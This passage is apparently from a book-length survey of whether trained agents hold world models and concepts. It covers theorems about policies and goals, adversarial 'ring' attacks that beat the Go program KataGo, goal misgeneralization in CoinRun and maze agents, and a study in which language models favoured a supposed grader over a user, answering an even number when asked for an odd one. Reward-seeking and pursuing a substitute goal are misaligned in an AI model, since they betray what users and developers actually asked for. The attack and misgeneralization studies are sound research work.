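Rare events are harder to recover. At depth 51, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the event ever happens.

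The proof gives the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a robot can try to cross a patch of ice, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. A researcher who doesn't know this number asks the robot to raise one arm and then make ten attempts. The robot meets the goal if it raises its left arm and at most $k$ attempts succeed, or if it raises its right arm and more than $k$ succeed. Since chance decides each attempt, the only choice that matters is which arm to raise.

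When $k$ is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. When $k$ is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62%, so it raises its left. The researcher sees the robot switch arms at 7, divides 7 by the ten attempts and gets 0.7. The robot would also switch at 7 if the true probability were 0.72, so the researcher needs more attempts to distinguish the two. Each attempt takes two subgoals and raising an arm takes one more, so a depth of 51 corresponds to 25 attempts. An imperfect robot may raise the wrong arm when the alternatives are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less accurate.

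Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, about agents that are perfect at goals they have to achieve with their next action. The policy of such an agent puts no limits on any individual transition probability. To reach a certain room in one step, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether its two best actions work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

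The researchers tried their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The paper's title uses "contain" in a limited sense. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they note that the agent may not use this model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Similarly, someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a table of tides that never mentions the moon. The method also recovers how the world actually works, which may differ from any model the agent uses to choose its actions.

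The theorem by Richens and colleagues also requires the observer to know the agent's goal. They derive a world model from a policy and a goal, whereas planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and other methods infer a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem can't establish that an agent represents a goal, because the goal is one of its premises.

### An agent with one reward

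This theorem doesn't cover an agent trained only to win, because the agent's policy takes a position as input but no goal. A researcher can't vary $k$ and look for the point where the agent switches, because they have no way to give the agent any goal other than winning.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, investigated how much can be learned from such an agent. They consider a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and a reward that depends on the state. The agent's policy assigns one action to each state and earns as much reward as possible. An observer who knows the reward but nothing about the world learns exactly

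$$I(X;\Pi) = n\log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

about the world $X$ from seeing the optimal policy Π. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Each is optimal in one eighth of all possible worlds, so seeing the optimal policy rules out seven eighths of them, which amounts to 3 bits of information. Describing the world completely takes far more. Each of the six combinations of state and action can lead to any of three states, and two of those probabilities determine the third, so the world has 12 free probabilities. Recording even one yes-or-no fact about each would take 12 bits. The gap grows with the size of the world. With 100 states and two actions, the policy provides 100 bits, while the world has 19,800 free probabilities.

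The eight policies have equal shares because the action names are arbitrary. If "left" is best in some state, there is another possible world where "left" and "right" have swapped effects in that state, so "right" is best. Harwood and colleagues show that such swaps match the worlds where one policy is optimal with those where any other policy is.

The result depends on the observer's *prior*, which is what the observer believes beforehand. In the main proof, the observer considers all combinations of transition probabilities equally likely. The result also holds for any other prior that stays the same when the actions' names are swapped. For priors without this symmetry, $n\log_2 m$ is only an upper limit. For example, an observer who already suspects that "left" is usually best learns less from seeing the agent go left.

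The number of bits is the same for every reward that varies between states, but the bits describe which action is best in each state, and that depends on the reward. Even an agent that maximises only its next reward can provide the full $n\log_2 m$ bits if it might start in any state. This is compatible with the second theorem of Richens and colleagues, because knowing that one action is better than another doesn't determine how likely either is to work.

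If an agent is optimal for a single reward, its behaviour must therefore contain some information about its world, but only a small part of what there is to know. MuZero's training takes advantage of this, since its model can be wrong about much of the game as long as it predicts rewards, values and moves correctly.

### Average performance and hidden information

Harwood and colleagues assume perfect play, and Richens and colleagues assume reliable performance on every goal up to a certain depth. Both assume the agent sees the complete state of its world. Nayebi (2026) relaxes these assumptions in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The agent only has to do well on average over a set of tests, its choices may be partly random, and it may see only part of its world.

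In each test the agent bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose the more likely outcome has probability 0.5 + $m$ and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$. Compared with perfect betting, the agent loses a fraction

$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

of its possible success. If the more likely outcome has a probability of 80%, $m$ is 0.3 and the formula gives δ = 0.75$w$. An agent that loses only 3% on such bets therefore makes the wrong one just 4% of the time. When $m$ is close to zero, the bet is almost a coin toss, so even an agent that ignores the question loses very little.

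The same reasoning applies to memory. A player in a strategy game might see the same empty clearing in two matches. In one, an enemy army has just entered the woods behind it, and the chance of an attack is 80%. In the other, the army has marched away, and the chance is 20%. If the player's memory is the same in both cases, the player has to bet the same way and will be right half the time on average. A player who remembered where the army went would be right 80% of the time. Forgetting therefore lowers the success rate from 80% to 50%, a relative reduction of 37.5%. Nayebi proved that an agent whose average loss is low enough can't have the same memory after histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

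These bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not. To find out how likely, the researcher can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, a perfect agent's choices show the probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

Nayebi's results also cover situations where the right bet depends on a lasting condition that the agent can't currently see. To do well, the agent has to keep track of this condition in its memory. Nayebi compares such memories to signals that influence behaviour across many tasks and that neuroscientists associate with emotion, but doesn't claim the agent feels anything.

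Under stronger assumptions, agents with different designs must make the same distinctions. Suppose two agents come arbitrarily close to perfect betting on the same tests, and neither agent's memory separates histories unless some test requires different confident bets after them. The two memories must then divide the histories into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. Without the condition on memory, one agent can keep distinctions that the other lacks and do equally well. This may partly explain why 16 pairs of networks in an experiment described earlier had matching accuracy but different internal representations.

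Susan and Greg, the players who see tic-tac-toe as sums and as a grid, could satisfy both conditions and so converge in this way, yet a rule change that is easy for one of them can be hard for the other. The theorem covers which situations an agent groups together on the tested tasks, but not how it computes the groups or how well they carry over to new rules. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

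*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original proof to agents that may act randomly and see only part of the state. The agent still receives goals, and it must succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't act randomly, goals with just two alternative sequences are enough.

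On the ice, for example, the researcher could ask the robot to choose between succeeding once and failing several times in a row. If a perfect robot chooses seven failures in a row over one success, but one success over eight failures in a row, each attempt must succeed with a probability between about 0.19 and 0.20. Comparisons like this also give more precise estimates than the original method as the goals get deeper.

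The extension to hidden information applies even if the agent can't see anything, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and the agent may achieve one without noticing. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it has made all the required attempts. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, or if the goals referred only to what it can observe.

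### Applying the theorems to chess

Chess violates several of these assumptions. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other. Pawns can't move backwards and captured pieces don't return, so most positions can't occur again in the same game. This is fairly easy to fix by treating the start of a new game as another step, so that any position that has arisen once can arise again.

The opponent is a larger problem because the theorems require fixed transition probabilities. The probabilities stay fixed if the opponent's habits never change, and the opponent's replies are then part of the world the agent has to learn. But in self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, so the theorems could apply to the finished agent playing a frozen copy of itself, but not to the whole of training.

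The requirement to pursue many goals is the hardest to meet. For the method of Richens and colleagues to work, a chess agent would have to accept goals such as reaching a certain position 25 times, over as many games as needed, and having the opponent capture a bishop there at most 12 times. An agent that could achieve every goal of this kind would reveal the rules exactly and the opponent's habits approximately. The rules would be exact because the error bound is zero for any transition that always or never happens. AlphaZero can't take such instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

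The result by Harwood and colleagues holds for a single goal but requires perfect play, and nobody has shown that AlphaZero plays perfectly. It also assumes only one optimal policy. This is true of almost all worlds if every combination of transition probabilities is equally likely, but chess is an exception because most of its transitions have a probability of exactly zero and several moves are often equally good. The agent's choice between two winning moves gives no information about the game.

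None of the theorems therefore proves that a chess agent must have a world model, let alone concepts such as king safety. But a weaker argument from Nayebi's work does apply to chess. Choosing a move resembles a bet on which continuation is more likely to win. If two kinds of position require different moves and the wrong move usually loses, a strong agent has to respond to them differently. Researchers found that AlphaZero's network distinguishes positions where the opponent threatens checkmate, which fits this argument.

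### The same information in a lookup table

A more basic objection to using these theorems as evidence for concepts is that the results of Richens, Harwood and their colleagues depend only on the agent's policy. They therefore apply equally to a giant table that lists the right action for every situation and goal. Michie's matchboxes are a small example of such a table. By the measure of Harwood and colleagues, a perfect set of matchboxes carries as much information about tic-tac-toe as a neural network that makes the same moves.

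The table might not have to be very large. The world in the experiment by Richens and colleagues has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and estimating each to within 0.1 takes about 25 either-or goals. A table of about 50,000 entries, each recording which of two actions a perfect agent would take first, would therefore contain a world model of that accuracy. But nothing in the table groups situations together, as a concept would.

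Nayebi's memory theorem is about the agent's internal state, but a table can satisfy it too. Under the theorem, an agent can't merge histories that need different bets, and a table with a separate entry for every history merges none. An agent needs concepts only if something prevents it from storing every case separately.

The need to save memory is one such limit. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) uses it to repair Conant and Ashby's argument. Here the regulator receives information in two stages and then has to make the best possible decision. Between the stages, it can keep only a summary of what it received in the first, and that summary must be as small as possible. The information in the second stage determines which of many problems the regulator has to solve.

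Suppose a hiker studies a valley from a hilltop in the morning but doesn't learn where to go until noon. The hiker can carry only one small note. If the hiker already knew the destination, a list of turns would be enough. Since it could be anywhere, the note has to include everything the hiker saw that might matter for some destination, and it should leave out everything else, such as the shapes of the clouds. Two views that imply the same things about the valley should lead to the same note.

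Wentworth proved that under these conditions the smallest adequate summary is equivalent to the regulator's best estimate of the probability of each state the system might be in. The summary has to distinguish situations whenever the difference might matter for one of the possible problems, and to save memory it has to treat situations alike when they imply the same things. The resulting internal distinctions group situations and guide decisions, so they meet the earlier definition of a concept.

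This argument suits an agent with a single goal better than the theorem of Richens and colleagues does, because the second stage can present a new position instead of a new goal. For a chess network, the training games are the first stage, the weights are the summary and the position on the board is the second stage. The match is only approximate, because training doesn't find the best possible network or the smallest adequate set of weights. A real network may therefore keep many distinctions it doesn't need.

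An agent with unlimited memory would still have to handle new situations. As in backgammon, it meets only a tiny fraction of all chess positions in training, and a table has no entry for the rest. A search program can partly get around this by working out some positions move by move without recognising anything in them. The case for concepts is therefore strongest for a network that plays well without search, as Leela's BT4 does.

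Neither limit determines which concepts an agent will form. The Hex agent kept filling dead cells, since a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided. An agent can also group positions wrongly and still do well in training if the mistake rarely matters in its training games, which may be why a superhuman Go program lacked a basic concept of the game.

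## Go: a superhuman player that lacked a basic concept

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It beats top professionals, but it misjudges whether certain large groups of stones are in danger. Someone who has played for a few months could often save these groups.

### Stones that live or die together

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more territory than the other. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes the capture rule. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the opponent captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties. If its owner adds a stone beside it, the pair has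 six, and the opponent has to fill all six to capture either stone.

A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it even with best play. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty points. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed on either one would have no liberties. A group's shape matters only because it affects liberties and connections, so the same rule applies to a line, a lump or a ring.

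KataGo had more help with this concept than AlphaZero did. It learned mainly through self-play and search, but its programmers also included liberty counts in the network's input and trained it to predict which player would own each point of the board. Ownership depends largely on which groups survive.

### An opponent that loses to beginners

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, the *adversary*, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo rather than copies of itself, facing early, weak versions before the strongest one. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

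The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-coded rule and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness.

The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that link up into a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually escape with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until escape is impossible, and the adversary captures the entire ring.

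The adversary's results depended on how much KataGo searched. A *visit* is one step of the search, which usually adds one position.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but not reliably. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move every time.

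The adversary took about 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo and was still a weak Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it.

People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), learned it from the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally let a human professional beat anyone. The attack also worked against Leela Zero, a separate Go program, so the weakness doesn't come only from KataGo's design.

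### What changes when the ring breaks

During most of a losing game, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

To find out what causes the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone. This didn't affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point, but KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. The evaluation therefore depended on the ring itself, not just on whether the group could survive.

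The researchers also compared the network's activity on these positions and found the clearest difference in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions. Swapping another stone didn't produce this pattern when the ring was already broken. The channels are clearly connected with the mistake, but the researchers didn't test whether altering them would make KataGo defend its stones. They suggest that the root cause may lie in earlier layers.

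David Wu, who created KataGo, offers a possible explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post. Wu compares the network to a game of telephone, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. People in a row could count the exits near them by each adding to a number and passing it along. If the row became a circle and nobody remembered where the count started, the number would keep growing as it went round. KataGo may count the ring's liberties repeatedly in this way and so judge the group to be much safer than it is. KataGo receives liberty counts as input, but it could still make this mistake because it has to combine them with other information to work out whether the group will survive.

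### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. Later networks easily beat the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat these networks. They also tried two other ways to fix the weakness.

One defence was an arms race in which, over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. They trained the transformer from scratch on games it played against itself.

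In all the results below, the programs used 65,536 visits per move. The figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own account of the project.

| Repair | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

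These figures come from different adversaries, so they aren't evidence that the May 2024 network was worse than the one before it. The repairs did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the cause, though a transformer could learn a similarly faulty way of counting. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) shows how self-play can preserve a mistake. In games where perfect play is known, it found positions that the player to move should have lost but won because the opponent didn't exploit the advantage. Training on those results then teaches the agent to overrate the positions. If two copies of KataGo both evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the game's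 result won't correct the error.

Self-play can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On positions from 24 ring-attack games, the attack had a 70% chance of success against the purely convolutional network and a 24% chance against the one that also had transformer layers. Rings are rare in human games too, so the weakness may come from a lack of examples in both kinds of training.

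KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and its developers released a transformer version in August. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new version misreads complicated fights less often. But there seems to be no published test of any of these networks against new ring attacks, so it isn't known whether the weakness remains.

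### A missing concept or a misapplied one?

Suppose a child uses the word "bird" for any animal that flies. This works for sparrows and gulls, but leaves out penguins and includes bats. Another child knows what birds are but mistakes a distant penguin for a seal. Both get the penguin wrong, but only the first child has a substitute for the concept. Correcting the second child should also help with other penguins. The first child may memorise penguins as an exception and still get ostriches wrong.

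KataGo may likewise have a substitute for the concept of a living group, such as a running total of signs of safety, that gives the right answer for nearly every group in an ordinary game. Or it may have the concept and misapply it to rings. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, another forum post, similarly suggests that KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another.

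The failed repairs suggest that KataGo relied on a substitute for the concept. It learned to handle the rings it was trained on, but slightly different rings still defeated it. Tseng and colleagues point out that the variations look minor to people and don't make the attack noticeably harder to defend against. If KataGo had the concept and made just one mistake in applying it to rings, fixing that mistake should have helped against all of them.

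The range of failures is harder to interpret. One of the new adversaries beat the December 2023 network without rings, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that another kind of Go program also misjudges rare patterns. These cases suggest that such programs have many gaps. But most of the reliable attacks on KataGo used rings, as one would expect if it had a mostly sound concept with one serious fault.

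Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs do not represent ring shapes at all. This seems too strong, because the channels in layer 26 respond differently when a ring is complete. KataGo represents something about the ring but evaluates its safety incorrectly.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the network. Researchers could train a probe on ordinary groups to predict whether each one will survive, then apply it to rings at every layer. If the probe detected the ring's danger correctly at one layer and a later layer overrode it, KataGo would have the concept but misapply it. If the probe failed on rings at every layer, KataGo would more likely be using a substitute for the concept, though a failed probe isn't conclusive. Copying the layer 26 activity from a broken ring into a complete one could also show whether those channels cause the mistake, but not which kind of mistake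 it is, since either kind could pass through them.

At present the substitute seems more likely than the concept itself, mainly because the repairs carried over so poorly. The difference may be one of degree, because if researchers corrected the substitute for enough kinds of ring, it would eventually agree with the concept in every position that anyone could reach.

### Human blind spots

People have persistent blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, even to someone who has measured them, because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Strong Go players also miscount liberties when two large groups are racing to capture each other.

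But people can check their impression by another method. They can measure the lines and trust the ruler, and a Go player who is unsure about a ring can trace the connected stones and count their liberties. This works even for a shape the player has never seen, and a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation.

A person can check the lines in the illusion with a ruler. KataGo's closest equivalent is its search, which follows the rules exactly and would find the capture if it explored the right moves for long enough. But the network that misjudges the ring also guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches, so the search can miss the capture too.

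The comparison is a little unfair because KataGo's weights don't change after a defeat, whereas a person who loses a ring of stones once will watch for the next one. But even when its developers trained it on rings, KataGo generalised poorly.

### What winning requires

Leela's missed checkmate may not have affected the result, because another move also won. KataGo's mistake loses games, so the reward for winning would correct it if the mistake came up often enough in training. But KataGo trained against copies of itself, and those games rarely tested whether it could judge a ring. Even Nayebi's theorems about successful agents therefore don't imply that it could.

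Winning therefore favours concepts that give the right answers in the situations that decide an agent's training games, but it doesn't force the agent to form the right concepts. The agent's concepts may closely match human ones in those situations and still differ elsewhere, even under the same rules. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world favours them. The failure is only modest evidence, because KataGo and human players agree about the great majority of groups.

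A stronger Go program can be more vulnerable to some attacks. Wang and colleagues found that an early version of KataGo often defended its groups unnecessarily, and they suspect that this happened to protect it from some attacks on large groups. Those attacks succeeded more often against later versions, which played more efficiently.

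## Maze games: agents that pursue something other than their reward

KataGo misjudged rings of stones, but it was still playing to win. Training can also produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong outcome. The clearest cases come from simple games in which researchers moved the object the agent had been rewarded for reaching and watched where the agent went.

### The coin at the end of the level

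*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right, past monsters and other obstacles.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model-free agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels. The agent saw the screen and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

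The reward was correct, but in the training levels "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves, so both earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different outcome.

An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, while a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

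The same kind of agent can learn to seek the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere in the level.

Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information in another way. After the usual training, a second agent was shown pictures, without rewards, from levels where the coin had been moved. An algorithm produced two guesses about what had earned the reward, roughly "reaching the coin" and "reaching the end". Training on 100,000 levels had not settled which was right, so a person made a single choice between them. The agent then trained on the chosen guess and collected 71.7% of the coins.

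### When parts of an agent disagree

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate, which training uses to judge the policy's moves. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned something like "go right" and the value estimate something like "be at the wall", so parts of the same agent can learn different goals.

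In another of their games, the agent picked up keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good means to opening chests. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it even got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

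### How much evidence the reward has to give

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how often the intended goal and its substitute must differ during training for an agent to learn the intended one. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse still headed for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. In a similar game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in 1% of the mazes.

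Rare exceptions may not help. Suppose the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a hundred. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse.

The researchers therefore tried choosing mazes by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent actually gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training returns to those mazes more often. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the mazes were exceptions. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 was an exception, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward exactly. With cruder estimates,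 the method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

### Inside the cheese maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right.

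The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the agent was more likely to reach cheese just behind a wall than the walking distance would suggest.

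About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Eleven of these channels were active at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these eleven channels with activity from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

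The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single point in one channel, one number out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well the further the chosen place was from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

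To study the two attractions separately, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the top-right path reached higher. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, which suggests that the attractions are at least partly independent. Adding the cheese vector did little to increase the agent's attraction to cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did little to reduce its attraction to the corner.

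The cheese channels are among the best evidence that any of these agents represents a goal, because they mark a place and changing them changes where the agent goes. But they may represent only where the cheese is. Someone who tricks a dog into thinking there is food in the next room can make it go there without changing what it wants. Removing the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the researchers may have changed what the network detected without changing how it responds to cheese.

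### Old goals that persist

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents further with a different object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first.

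The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices with

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

This formula identified the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. The training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among objects that earned no reward.

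Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In each case, following either colour or shape would have earned the reward in training, so the preference must have come from something else, such as the network's design or the way the objects looked.

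After the second round of training, agents were also still attracted to features from the first. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which training raises an object's total score to a fixed level and then stops. If that level is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross gives 5 points to "red" and 5 to "cross". If the next goal is a red ring, it already has 5 points for being red, so training splits the remaining 5 between "red", which rises to 7.5, and "ring", which gets only 2.5. If the second goal were a black ring instead, "ring" would get 5. What an agent pursues can therefore depend on its earlier training as well as its latest reward. However, each agent came from a single training run, and all of them used the same kind of network.

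### Could the reward itself become the goal?

The CoinRun agent might in principle have aimed at the reward itself, rather than the coin or the end of the level. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner, who supervised the cheese-maze study, argued against expecting this. When an agent runs right and reaches a coin, training strengthens whatever produced the running, but the CoinRun network, like AlphaZero's, never receives the reward as an input. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

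Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. High training scores don't show that an agent is a reward optimizer, because the pizza and the reward always come together in training.

One objection is that the argument covers only some agents. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. One example is MuZero, whose search favours actions with more predicted reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, as the CoinRun training did.

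Another reply is that more capable agents that learn many tasks may learn to seek reward. A habit of running right helps in CoinRun but not in chess, whereas "work out what earns reward here and do it" helps in both. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, if the tasks are diverse enough, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after training even when it is very unlikely at the start. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also favour several related motives. Rewarded behaviour alone may not show which of these motives an agent has, just as it could not show whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

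There is now evidence that some language models do act on beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the system that assigns reward, favoured a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the developer, favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences.

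The researchers applied this test to copies of an OpenAI model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew, while preferences between other authorities stayed close to zero. In a separate example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

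These models support the second reply, but they had been trained on text about graders and rewards before their reinforcement learning began. An agent that has seen only mazes would have to form those ideas from scratch. The test also doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

The earlier example of the rat and the moved water is an *outcome devaluation* test, which separates goals from habits by changing what an outcome is worth. In another version, after a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenters make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. They then test the rat without delivering any food, so it can't learn from new results, and it passes if it presses the lever less.

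The same animal can do either. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats tend to pass the test after moderate training and fail it after extensive training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version of the test that controls for hunger. Before the test, mice drank either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other one.

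van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the idea for reinforcement learning. In a small grid world, the exit at one end paid 4 and the exit at the other paid 2. After an agent had learned to go to the better exit, the researchers cut its reward to 1 and let the agent discover this only from squares right beside it. They then placed the agent in the middle of the grid. To pass, it had to head for the other exit at once, although it had never experienced the change from there.

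If it failed, training continued, with regular tests. The researchers added up the training steps between tests, weighting them by the share of attempts that failed:

| Method | Weighted training steps before it adapted |
|---|---|
| Learned model with thorough planning | 0 |
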